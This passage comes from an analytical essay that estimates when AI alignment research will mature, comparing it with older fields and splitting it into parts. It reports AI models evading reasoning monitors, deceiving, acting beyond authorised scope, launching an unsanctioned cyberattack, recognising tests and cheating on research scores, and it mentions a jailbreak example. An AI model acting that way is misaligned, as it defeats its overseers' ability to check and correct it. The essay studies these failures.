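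So the low end of the essay's range is believable, but the high end is not. Reaching 27,000 person-years at 20% growth would take a field of nearly 5,000 people in 2025. The essay uses a broader definition that includes academics and others who spend only part of their time on safety, but these additional people would have to outnumber McAleese's 1,100 by more than three to one. McAleese's count also includes people in policy and advocacy, who are not researching how to make AI systems do what people intend. Counting only the 600 technical people at 20% growth gives about 3,300 person-years, slightly below the bottom of the range.

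### From "10% done" to a date

The essay's figures also imply a forecast in years. If a field has finished a fraction *f* of its work and keeps growing at the same annual rate *g*, it will finish in ln(1/*f*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 20% annual growth, that is about 13 years if alignment is 10% done and 9 years if it is 20% done.

This forecast depends heavily on the field's growth rate. At 20% growth, all the work so far equals about five and a half years at the field's current size. If the field stopped growing now, alignment would need about 49 more years if it is 10% done, or 22 if it is 20% done. The author wanted growth to rise to 50% a year, which he calculated would bring the total work to four times its present level within five years. Alignment would then be 40% or 80% done, compared with 25% or 50% at the present growth rate. Since he hoped to have at least five years before human-level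 AI, he concluded that the field is not on track to finish in time.

These forecasts assume that a person-year always produces the same amount of progress. A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that researchers in the 2020s get more done in a year than those of the 1800s, because they have better tools and share results faster. The author replied that his 10% guess already allowed for this because it was based on recent progress. That is a fair defence of the guess, but not of his comparison with steam engines, which treats a person-year in 1870 as equal to one today.

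P versus NP is a more serious difficulty for the whole approach. Mathematicians had spent 3,000–6,000 person-years on it by early 2026, mostly learning which kinds of proof cannot work. The author guessed "very arbitrarily" that a solution would take 6,000–60,000 in total. That is about the same as boiler safety, although Olah's scale puts P versus NP two steps higher. It was harder because few people could contribute and nobody knew which approach would succeed, so a government could not have solved it by hiring more people, as the United States did with Apollo. The author accepted this, and wrote that beyond Apollo the scale measures the need for a new way of thinking instead of the amount of work. We therefore can't use a count of person-years to determine whether alignment is an engineering project or an unsolved puzzle, although the forecast depends on which it is.

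The total may not be fixed either. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* treats alignment as a continuing effort to keep methods ahead of what the newest models require. A technique that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. On that view, a field could be 80% done with today's systems and fall back to 20% when a more capable one arrives, without anyone losing knowledge. Engineers also raised the pressure in boilers over time, but an inspector could read the pressure from a gauge and look up what the metal could withstand.

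## The estimates side by side, and how far to adjust them

Few people recorded how many person-years went into older fields, but historians recorded the dates of events. A forecaster can therefore compare cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics in calendar years, counting each from an early and a late start date.

| Field | Start | Self-sustaining | Agreed definitions | Working methods | Standard practice |
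|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1949 | 33 | 42–55 | 49 | 69 |
| Cryptography | 1976 | 6 | 15–28 | 22 | 42 |
| Computer security | 1970 | 10 | 13–29 | 34–39 | 56+ |
| Computer security | 1972 | 8 | 11–27 | 32–37 | 54+ |
| Molecular biology | 1933 | 18 | 24–33 | 40 | 37–49 |
| Molecular biology | 1938 | 13 | 19–28 | 35 | 32–44 |
| Bioethics | 1947 | 37 | 32 | 79+ | 44 |
| Bioethics | 1966 | 18 | 13 | 60+ | 25 |

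A range means more than one date is defensible, and a plus sign means the field had not reached the end point by 2026.

Counting from the early dates, the four fields took an average of 24.5 years to become self-sustaining, close to the median of 22.5 years in Snodin and Kinniment's sample of ten fields. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but their sample has no figures for the other three end points.

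### How old is alignment?

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe how to design a benevolent AI. Alignment is 25 years old if it began then, and 12 if it began in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership.

Leaving out alignment's unproductive years while counting those of other fields makes alignment look too young and the remaining wait too long. Molecular biology's total, for example, includes more than a decade in which most molecular biologists believed that genes were made of protein. This weakens a possible argument for the later date based on Guzey's essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, in which he recalled feeling that people had worked on the problem for ages with basically no real progress.

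For the same reason, it makes sense to use 2001 with the other fields' early dates and 2014 with their late ones. Even that is only roughly consistent, since 1960 would be a better match for the early bioethics date. These are the years remaining until alignment has working methods, under every combination of start dates:

| Field | Early start, alignment from 2001 | Late start, alignment from 2014 | Early start, alignment from 2014 | Late start, alignment from 2001 |
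|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 24 | 10 | 37 | −3 |
| Computer security | 9–14 | 20–25 | 22–27 | 7–12 |
| Molecular biology | 15 | 23 | 28 | 10 |
| Bioethics | 54+ | 48+ | 67+ | 35+ |

Two people who both compare alignment to cryptography, and both use working methods as the end point, can still reach estimates 40 years apart. One may find that alignment should have had working methods three years ago, and the other that it needs another 37 years.

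The other end points give equally wide ranges, even with early dates matched to 2001 and late dates to 2014. The estimated date for alignment becoming self-sustaining is between 15 years ago and 12 years from now. The estimate for agreed definitions is between 12 years ago and 30 years from now, and the estimate for its methods becoming standard practice is 12 to 44 years from now, or later if computer security is the comparison.

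### Which choice matters most

If two forecasters differ only in the end point they choose, their estimates of maturation time will be about 21 years apart on average. If they differ only in the field, the gap is about 14 years, and if they differ only in the older field's start date, it is about 13. These averages use the middle of each range and the minimum for end points that a field has not reached. Without bioethics, the most unusual of the four fields, the gaps are 19, 11 and 11 years.

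People playing reference-class tennis argue mostly about which field to use, but they would often do better to agree first on what "mature" means. The choice of start date changes the estimate a great deal for cryptography but hardly at all for computer security.

The dates behind these averages are also judgment calls, and they weren't made by a panel of impartial historians. For example, Wyatt's and Zwart's dates for when molecular biology matured differ by 50 years. Someone else choosing the dates could therefore easily get different averages, though these are still useful for seeing which choices matter.

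### How alignment differs from the older fields

A forecaster who has an average from past fields still has to decide how much to adjust it. Six differences come up most often:

- Changing object of study (slower): Biologists could study the same phage strain for decades, but AI companies keep replacing their models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, released two more models that month and planned another for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
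- No agreed test of success (slower): OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. It also found that the model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, mostly when researchers told it to. Nobody has an accepted way to combine such findings into a pass or a fail.
- More money and people (faster): By McAleese's count, about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, while about fifty attended the first international phage symposium. Phage research was only one part of molecular biology, but the gap is still large. Even so, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them.
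- Commercial pressure (either way): Companies have money to fix failures that customers notice, but competition gives them less time to look for the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
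- AI research help (faster): Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods at about $4 an hour each. They paid human researchers $150 an hour.
- Fast experiments (faster): In the same study, testing an idea took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow down on harder failures, which may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days.

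Counting how many differences point each way doesn't settle anything, because one large difference can outweigh several small ones.

### Applying the formula

Kahneman and Tversky's formula moves an intuitive estimate toward the average of a class. With early dates matched to 2001, late dates matched to 2014, and bioethics counted at its minimum, the four fields give an average of about 26 more years until alignment has working methods, rounded here to 25. A forecaster impressed by AI help with research and by fast experiments might expect it to take only 8.

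With a predictability of 0.2, the corrected estimate is 25 + 0.2 × (8 − 25) = 21.6 years. With a predictability of 0.6, it is 25 + 0.6 × (8 − 25) = 14.8 years.

The class average affects the estimate about as much as the predictability does. Leaving out bioethics, which is a poor guide to working methods, lowers the average to about 18 years and the corrected estimate to 16 years at a predictability of 0.2. Keeping bioethics and trusting the details three times as much, with a predictability of 0.6, gives almost the same estimate.

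To justify 0.6, a forecaster shown two young fields would have to pick correctly, about 80% of the time, which one will have working methods first. For 0.2, being right 60% of the time is enough. People could test this by giving forecasters descriptions written when each field was young. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 40 independent pairs, or 80 fields, and the forecasters mustn't recognise the fields. Nobody appears to have run such a test.

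Kahneman and Tversky suggested that forecasters without records rank a forecast's predictability against that of familiar ones. A publisher might decide that book sales are easier to predict than the winning margin in a football game but harder than the temperature two days ahead. In research they cite, weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, and the ranges contained the right answer about as often as they should have. Those forecasters face similar conditions repeatedly and learn the result the next day. Someone forecasting when a research field will mature has neither advantage.

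Kahneman and Tversky also warned that people tend to overestimate predictability. Once people know how something turned out, they think it was easier to foresee than it was, and they remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. Surprises are memorable too, which can make people underestimate predictability. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. The story is some evidence that experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near, but people repeat it because the error was so large.

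Some end points are probably more predictable than others. Snodin and Kinniment found some signs that a field was about to become self-sustaining, but there is nothing comparable for working methods, so a predictability of 0.2 is easier to defend there than 0.6. At 0.2, knowing the details leaves the range of likely outcomes 98% as wide as the range for the class.

### One multiplier or several weights

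Forecasters often apply a single multiplier instead, for example by assuming that alignment will move twice as fast as older fields. They could also give more weight to fields that are more similar to alignment, a method that Lovallo and colleagues tested on film revenues.

Without bioethics, and with the late start dates, the three remaining fields give estimates of 10, 22.5 and 23 more years until working methods, an average of 18.5. A forecaster might give computer security three times the weight of molecular biology, and cryptography twice the weight of molecular biology. That barely changes the average, which becomes 18.4. No set of weights can bring the estimate below 10 or above 23.

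That limit is useful when past fields already differ in the relevant way. Cryptographers, unlike biologists, had to deal with intelligent opponents, so giving cryptography more weight is a reasonable way to allow for opponents. But none of the older fields had AI agents doing much of the research while the field matured. Weighting can't account for an advantage that every field in the class lacked, so a forecaster who thinks this AI help matters needs a multiplier.

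The multiplier for AI research help should apply only to the years when that help exists. The three fields took an average of 30.5 years to reach working methods, counting from their late dates. Halving the whole period and subtracting alignment's 12 years leaves about 3 years, but this assumes alignment has had AI research help since 2014. Halving only the remaining 18.5 years leaves about 9. Even 9 years may be too short, because AI may speed up some kinds of work much more than others.

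### Two common mistakes in adjusting

A list of real differences can still mislead if it includes only those that favour one side. Suppose an optimist lists money, AI research help and fast experiments, and cuts the remaining time by 30% for each in turn. This reduces the average from 18.5 years to 6.3. A pessimist lists the changing models, the lack of a test and commercial pressure, adds 30% for each, and gets 40.6 years. Both would say they had only corrected the average for known differences, but applying all six adjustments gives 13.9 years.

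One-sided lists are also unusually persuasive. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people predicted students' class standing from their grades. They made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident when they saw only the B. People tend to trust a few facts that agree more than a larger number that conflict. A forecaster can guard against this by asking someone who expects the opposite answer to add to the list before anyone assigns numbers.

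Counting one difference twice is harder to notice. AI research help and fast experiments are partly the same advantage, because AI agents speed up research largely by running many quick experiments. More money overlaps with both, since it pays for the agents and the chips. If AI help and fast experiments together only double the speed, the remaining 18.5 years should become about 9, but a forecaster who halves the time once for each gets less than 5.

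A factor can also be counted twice in different steps. A forecaster who gives computer security extra weight because of its commercial pressures should not then add years for commercial pressure. If an intuitive estimate of 8 years already includes AI help, the forecaster should not discount it for that help again after applying the formula.

Applying the formula can also correct an estimate twice, because some forecasters have already allowed for the unreliability of their impressions before stating a number. Kahneman and Tversky check for this with two questions. For alignment, a forecaster might be asked what proportion of fields would have looked more promising at the same age, and what proportion matured faster than the forecaster expects alignment to. If both answers are about one in twenty, the forecaster has converted the impression directly into a number, and the correction is appropriate.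 If the second answer is much closer to half, the forecaster has already made some of the correction.

### The objection that years are the wrong unit

Yudkowsky and Soares think extra time will not help much with aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, if people can't try again after failing. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they think that even with three hundred years to develop a theory, people would very likely settle on a wrong answer if they could not test it.

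Yudkowsky and Soares think that in science, researchers normally agree on something false until the evidence becomes too strong to ignore. Their example is astronomy. By the year 500, scholars had agreed that the Sun went around the Earth, and later scholars largely rejected Copernicus's alternative. Opinion began to change only after Galileo built a telescope and saw moons going around Jupiter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in alignment, the decisive evidence against a mistaken theory would be a hostile superintelligence, and nobody would survive to correct the theory.

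Retries can be worth more than time. Suppose each attempt takes ten years and has a 20% chance of success. A century allows ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only one attempt is possible, the chance is still 20% after three hundred years, unless researchers can improve their theory without trying it. This calculation understates the value of retries, because people usually learn something from each failure.

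This is a serious problem for every figure taken from an older field. Cryptographers replaced broken schemes, computer security improved after worms, and bioethics improved after scandals. These maturation times all come from fields that could survive their mistakes, so no multiplier or set of weights can convert them into an estimate for a field that can't.

In 2026 another writer argued that a single attempt could be fatal even if alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine. The writer asks readers to imagine designing a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, knowing they will die if they get it wrong. They can learn from earlier steam pumps, but not about brakes, which pumps don't need. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's vehicle of 1769 had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall.

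In the AI version of the story, developers find and fix the faults in one model and then build a far more capable one. Their methods fail on the new model in ways a little tinkering could have fixed, but the model passes their tests and escapes before they notice. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more confident that the field can succeed if it only has to train away problems that are easy to detect. The other writer replies that governments and developers aren't taking the risk seriously enough. If alignment is easy and methods carry over from weaker models, the writer thinks people will probably be okay, but still guesses a 10% chance of extinction.

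Galileo's telescope is an awkward example for Yudkowsky and Soares, though. Astronomers needed a better instrument to discover that the old astronomy was wrong, and using it wasn't dangerous. If researchers can get similar evidence from AI systems too weak to do irreversible damage, the lack of a second try matters much less.

### Can weaker models provide the retries?

The usual reply to the objection is that developers build a long series of models rather than going straight from pumps to fatal vehicles, and the weaker models fail in ways that people can survive and study.

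Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, for example, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, improved its monitoring and isolation, and strengthened its alignment training. It also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, 0%.

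The progress then partly reversed. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. Gangwar adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI cancelled the release.

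The evidence here supports both sides. OpenAI learned from a real failure within about two months and later detected a bad model before releasing it. But its improvements did not reliably carry over to a more capable successor, and OpenAI found this out only because the model misbehaved during testing. A critic also pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reasoned about the test itself in one evaluation. If models can tell when developers are testing them, good results are weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

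Controlled experiments show more clearly when fixes carry over. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, describes work with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers found vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and translated them for use in much larger ones. The translated vectors typically came within 5–10% of the success of vectors made directly for the larger model, across seven behaviours including refusing requests and flattering the user. The paper probably emphasises successes, because the policy it advocates depends on such transfer.

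Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a less encouraging attempt, the April study by Wen and colleagues. They trained a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 after another five days, using models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters.

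The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the training system for its commercial models. Anthropic thought this might be due to limitations of the trial, which tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. It also noted that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

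Chen and colleagues got better results in August. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, in small models. For each failure, the best method also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising for several tests at once mattered because methods that did well on only one did not generalise.

They also had a slightly weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The best approach closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72%. But the two models were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities.

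These successes are weaker evidence than they first appear. When Chen and colleagues moved to a larger model, they trained it again with the same method. This shows that the method can work on a larger model, but not that a model's fixes last as it becomes more capable. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they studied only known failures that existing tests could measure.

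Researchers may also be unable to study some safety behaviour in small models. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that shared a design but differed in size, and found that models may need to reach a minimum size before they can learn complex safety behaviour. Above that size, the developer's alignment training mattered more than size. It is good news that developers have this influence, but researchers can't rehearse the training on a model below the threshold.

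More capable models have not behaved consistently worse so far. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, and later found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. However, a model that misbehaves less often isn't necessarily safer. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as great.

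The evidence therefore supports the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares only for failures that appear in models weak enough to correct, and only when the next model isn't too different from the last. For those failures, alignment gets retries much as older fields did, so those fields' maturation times are relevant. Researchers have not shown that the same approach would reveal a failure that appears only once an AI system can hide it or prevent people from correcting it. For a failure like that, more years would help only if researchers used them to find a tool that, like Galileo's telescope, could expose the mistake before anyone built the dangerous system.

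## Whether alignment is one field or several

Some alignment researchers fix failures that developers can see in small models, while others build tools that could expose hidden ones. Still others attack models, design tests, prove theorems about idealised agents, or argue about whose wishes an AI system should follow. If these kinds of work mature at different speeds, no single past field is a good guide to all of them, and some people who disagree about the right comparison may have different kinds of work in mind.

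### Six parts and their closest past fields

Researchers have no standard way to divide alignment into parts. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) offers a list, but its author calls it rough and probably biased toward familiar areas. A reader replied with a similar list from the year before. The six parts below are a coarse division.

| Part | What its researchers want to know | Closest past field |
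|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What is happening inside a model? | Molecular biology |
| Oversight | How can people check work they couldn't do themselves? | Cryptography |
| Robustness | Does a model still behave well when someone tries to make it misbehave? | Computer security |
| Evaluation | How can a developer find out before release what a model will do? | Computer security |
| Theory of agents | What does it mean for a system to have a goal? | Cryptography |
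| Whose values count | Whose wishes should a system follow when people disagree? | Bioethics |

Oversight has a partial precedent in the 1980s, when cryptographers and other theorists studied an idealised version of a problem people rarely face, which is how to check someone far more capable than themselves. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the friend can see the difference, every answer will be right, but a friend who is bluffing will be right only half the time and has about a one in a million chance of getting through 20 rounds. She can check a claim that she could never confirm by looking, because it has a consequence that she can test repeatedly. Nobody knows whether the claim "this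 plan for aligning the next model will work" also has a consequence that people can test in this way.

Two parts of alignment resemble different sides of computer security. Robustness researchers resemble the people who find and patch flaws. Evaluators resemble the NSA centre that rated products under the Orange Book. The centre's ratings turned out to be a poor guide to how well a product withstood attack.

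Agent theorists try to define words like "agent" and "goal" precisely enough to prove theorems about them, much as Goldwasser and Micali did for "secure". Someone who doubts that good definitions exist would instead compare this part of alignment to P versus NP.

Dividing alignment into parts can settle some disputes and narrow others. Suppose one forecaster compares alignment to cryptography, which took about 22 years from 1976 to reach working methods, and another compares it to molecular biology, which took about 35 from 1938. These estimates conflict if both describe all of alignment, but they could both be right if the first describes oversight and the second interpretability. The forecasters can then argue about whether people must understand a model's insides before they trust it, and whether the questions they want to ask it resemble the question about the balls. Researchers can make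 progress on both issues by working with models, which they can't do on whether alignment "is" cryptography.

The forum commenter who expected alignment to need 30 to 40 years to become "normal science" was treating it as a single science of the kind Kuhn described. A participant in another LessWrong discussion thought Kuhn's account fits interpretability better than other areas or alignment as a whole. Kuhn wrote largely about sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, where rivals may not even agree on what counts as an explanation. Interpretability is closer to these sciences because its researchers now have fairly capable AI systems to examine. People in AI safety want a particular product, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, so they mostly agree on the goal but are unsure how to reach it. The participant therefore thought complex engineering projects such as Apollo deserved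 more attention as comparisons. The participant also doubted that Kuhn's ideas had clear empirical support beyond the cases in his own book.

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability is well past Kuhn's first stage. He says it has a paradigm, has had two waves of research within it, and has recently entered a crisis that may lead to a third wave. He warns that his argument is vague and partly subjective, and he calls the waves "mini paradigms", smaller than the paradigms Kuhn had in mind. Still, if he is roughly right, the main ideas in this part of alignment are changing much faster than once a generation.

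### How the parts combine

A forecaster with an estimate for each part still needs a rule for combining them. If alignment is mature only when every part is, the slowest part determines the date. If any one part would be enough, the fastest part determines it. If each part builds on the one before, the forecaster adds the times together.

The rule matters a great deal even when the parts are identical. Suppose there are four parts, each with an exponentially distributed maturation time averaging 20 years, independent of the others. If people work on all four at once, the first to finish takes an average of 20/4 = 5 years, by the same rule as for research directions started together. Under this distribution, an unfinished part still has an average of 20 years to go, however long people have already worked on it. So the next of the remaining three takes another 20/3 years on average, the next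 20/2, and the last 20:

5 + 6.7 + 10 + 20 ≈ 42 years

| What alignment requires | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four parts | 5 years |
| Any three of the four | 22 years |
| All four, developed at the same time | 42 years |
| All four, one after another | 80 years |

The wait for all four parts is twice the average wait for one, because at least one of the four usually runs late. Almost half the wait comes after the other three have finished.

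There are reasonable arguments both that solving one part of alignment could be enough and that every part is needed. Developers who could reliably read a model's intentions might manage without most of the other parts. But a model that researchers understand completely could still serve the wrong people. Some parts also seem to depend on others. For example, evaluators may need interpretability to find out whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

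The true rule is probably a mixture. For example, researchers may need oversight, robustness, and an understanding of AI systems, which could come either from looking inside them or from a theory of agents. With the same four distributions, that takes about 32 years. Two forecasters who agree on how long each part will take could therefore still disagree by decades about the total.

A minimum time for each part narrows these gaps, as it did for the research directions. If every part needs at least 15 years and the average is still 20, the first part matures after about 16 years and the last after about 25. Developing them in sequence still takes 80 years. The choice between "any" and "all" therefore matters most when the time for each part is hard to predict, as it is for research fields.

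The calculations also assume that the parts mature independently, and they probably don't. Better AI research assistants or a surge of funding would speed up all of them, and a collapse in funding would slow them all down. If the four times were perfectly correlated, so that every part matured in the same year, the average wait would be 20 years whether alignment needed one part or all four. If there were a 50% chance that the parts matured together and a 50% chance that they matured independently, the average wait would be 12.5 years for the first part and 31 for all four. Correlation therefore shortens the average wait if alignment needs every part and lengthens it if alignment needs only one.

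If the parts mature in sequence, correlation between them leaves the average total at 80 years but raises the standard deviation from 40 years to as much as 80. It can also change the odds of meeting a deadline. If the parts are independent, there is a 16% chance that all four mature within 20 years and a 98% chance that at least one does. With perfect correlation, both chances are 63%.

### How uneven progress has been

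The number of people working on each part of alignment varies widely. In McAleese's 2025 data on technical AI safety, the number of organisations grew by about 24% a year and the number of people by about 21%. The entries for interpretability groups add up to the equivalent of about 122 full-time people, nearly half of them at groups founded in 2024. Three evaluation organisations, all founded in 2023, had 100 between them. The theory of agents had 8, after losing 10 in 2024 when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on the list, moved from technical research to advocacy. The one group listed under value learning had 3.

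These totals are rough because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. For instance, all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability. Robustness and oversight have no category and mostly fall under "miscellaneous". A university researcher also objected that the count misses people who work on safety at places that don't describe themselves as doing safety work. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 122 to 8.

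Researchers have worked extensively on robustness for more than a decade and made little progress. Image classifiers have outperformed people on a standard test for nearly ten years, yet attackers can still fool current ones with changes too small to see, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Making models larger has helped little, if at all. The paper reports initial evidence that giving a language model more computing time to work out its answer does help, without the loss of ordinary performance that defences against such attacks usually cause.

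Nicholas Carlini, who has spent much of his career breaking such defences, warned alignment researchers about this history in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that language models look aligned in ordinary use, but people need them to be aligned in the worst case. In one attack he described, among others, a user asks for a napalm recipe, saying their mother used to read it to them at bedtime.

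Carlini also co-wrote a more pessimistic paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which argues that progress was slow even on "toy" problems, partly because researchers tested their defences poorly. In the usual toy problem, the attacker may change each pixel of an image by only a small fixed amount, so anyone can check whether an attack followed the rules and succeeded. Nobody has an equally clear rule for what counts as tricking a chatbot into a harmful answer. Carlini and his co-authors think the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

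Cryptographers found secure schemes only after they had defined security. Robustness researchers had an exact definition for their toy problem almost from the start but still have no method that reliably meets it, so writing good definitions may not be the hard part everywhere in alignment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, in which developers attack their own models to find weaknesses, regularly misses failures before release.

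Other failures have been much easier to reduce. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues' AI agents improved models on all ten failures they worked on. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

For the human side of that comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had each published on at least one of the failures and gave them up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both reduced the failure and kept the model's general abilities intact. But the comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the humans could not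 revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request, were among the ten failures. The agents' quick progress on them is compatible with Carlini's view that there has been almost none in this area, because the two claims concern different opponents. The agents trained small models against three kinds of attack, and their best method also held up against a new set of attacks and in audits where another AI invented fresh ones. But those audits lasted at most five turns, and a determined attacker can spend weeks studying one model. A defence that does well in these tests can still fail against such an attacker.

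The improvements may also have made the model worse at following detailed instructions. The best method lowered its score for this in all ten cases, by roughly 10 points in half of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because the test was too small to distinguish them from noise.

Some oversight work has also been fast and cheap. According to Anthropic, Wen and colleagues' agents took 800 combined hours and about $18,000 to get their result on learning from a weaker teacher, though the result didn't carry over to a commercial model.

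AI models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the scorers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the scorers about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it may have been little better than chance.

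Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the model had a fair chance, since the humans had about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web.

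Before discussion, the estimated agreement between the human researchers' scores was only 53%. Some of the disagreement came from misreading a proposal, but some was about whether particular techniques would work. A field whose experts disagree this much about what to try next probably hasn't settled on its methods.

These results suggest that research help from AI agents will widen the gaps between the parts, because agents can improve a score much more easily than they can judge an idea that nobody knows how to score. If alignment needs all four parts in the earlier example, this limits the value of that help. Even if agents completed two of them tomorrow, the other two would still take an average of 30 years.

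### The case for one field

The parts of alignment may all depend on the same unsolved problem of how to recognise a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it. Interpretability researchers need a solution to tell whether they are reading a model correctly, evaluators to know whether good behaviour will last after release, and overseers to know whether to trust the system's advice. Until someone solves this problem, steady progress on the measurable parts may be very weak evidence of how close alignment is to maturity.

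*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a version of this argument against a popular plan. Under the plan, AI agents help build a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. Developers automate more of the research each time, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks. The paper argues that this could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

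Part of the reason is that mistakes, like maturation times, can be correlated. Research results share assumptions and methods, the agents share weights and training data, and the people checking them share biases. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of the paper, an overall assessment that misjudges these connections can be badly wrong even if every individual piece of evidence is right. While correlated maturation times would bring the completion of all the parts closer, correlated mistakes could make the parts look complete when they aren't.

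There is already some evidence that measurable progress can mislead. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. It found that an agent could raise its score while missing the point of the task, and that some agents cheated brazenly. Each run also produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened.

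Chen and colleagues had less trouble. They caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried, and none of those 39 was among the methods they reported. In most of these cases, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a luckier score. But they acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. They also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, so when they worked on a more capable model, they made the agent deal with all ten failures at once. This supports the view that the failures are connected, although it doesn't show that one deep problem causes them.

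A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared the risk to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Autopilots met their specifications, yet aircraft still flew into the ground, because nobody had asked whether meeting the specification was the right test of safety. Researchers from outside the engineering teams, who studied human behaviour, then introduced ideas such as mode confusion, in which a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing. The example is a good warning about measurable progress, but it is also a reason to want several fields, since people from a different field noticed the mistake.

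The argument for a shared problem is strong for interpretability, oversight and evaluation, but weak for the question of whose values count. Even if researchers could read every intention in a model, people would still disagree about whose wishes it should follow, and settling that disagreement would not make anyone better at reading models. Alignment is therefore at least two fields, even if the technical parts turn out to be closely connected.

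### What splitting costs

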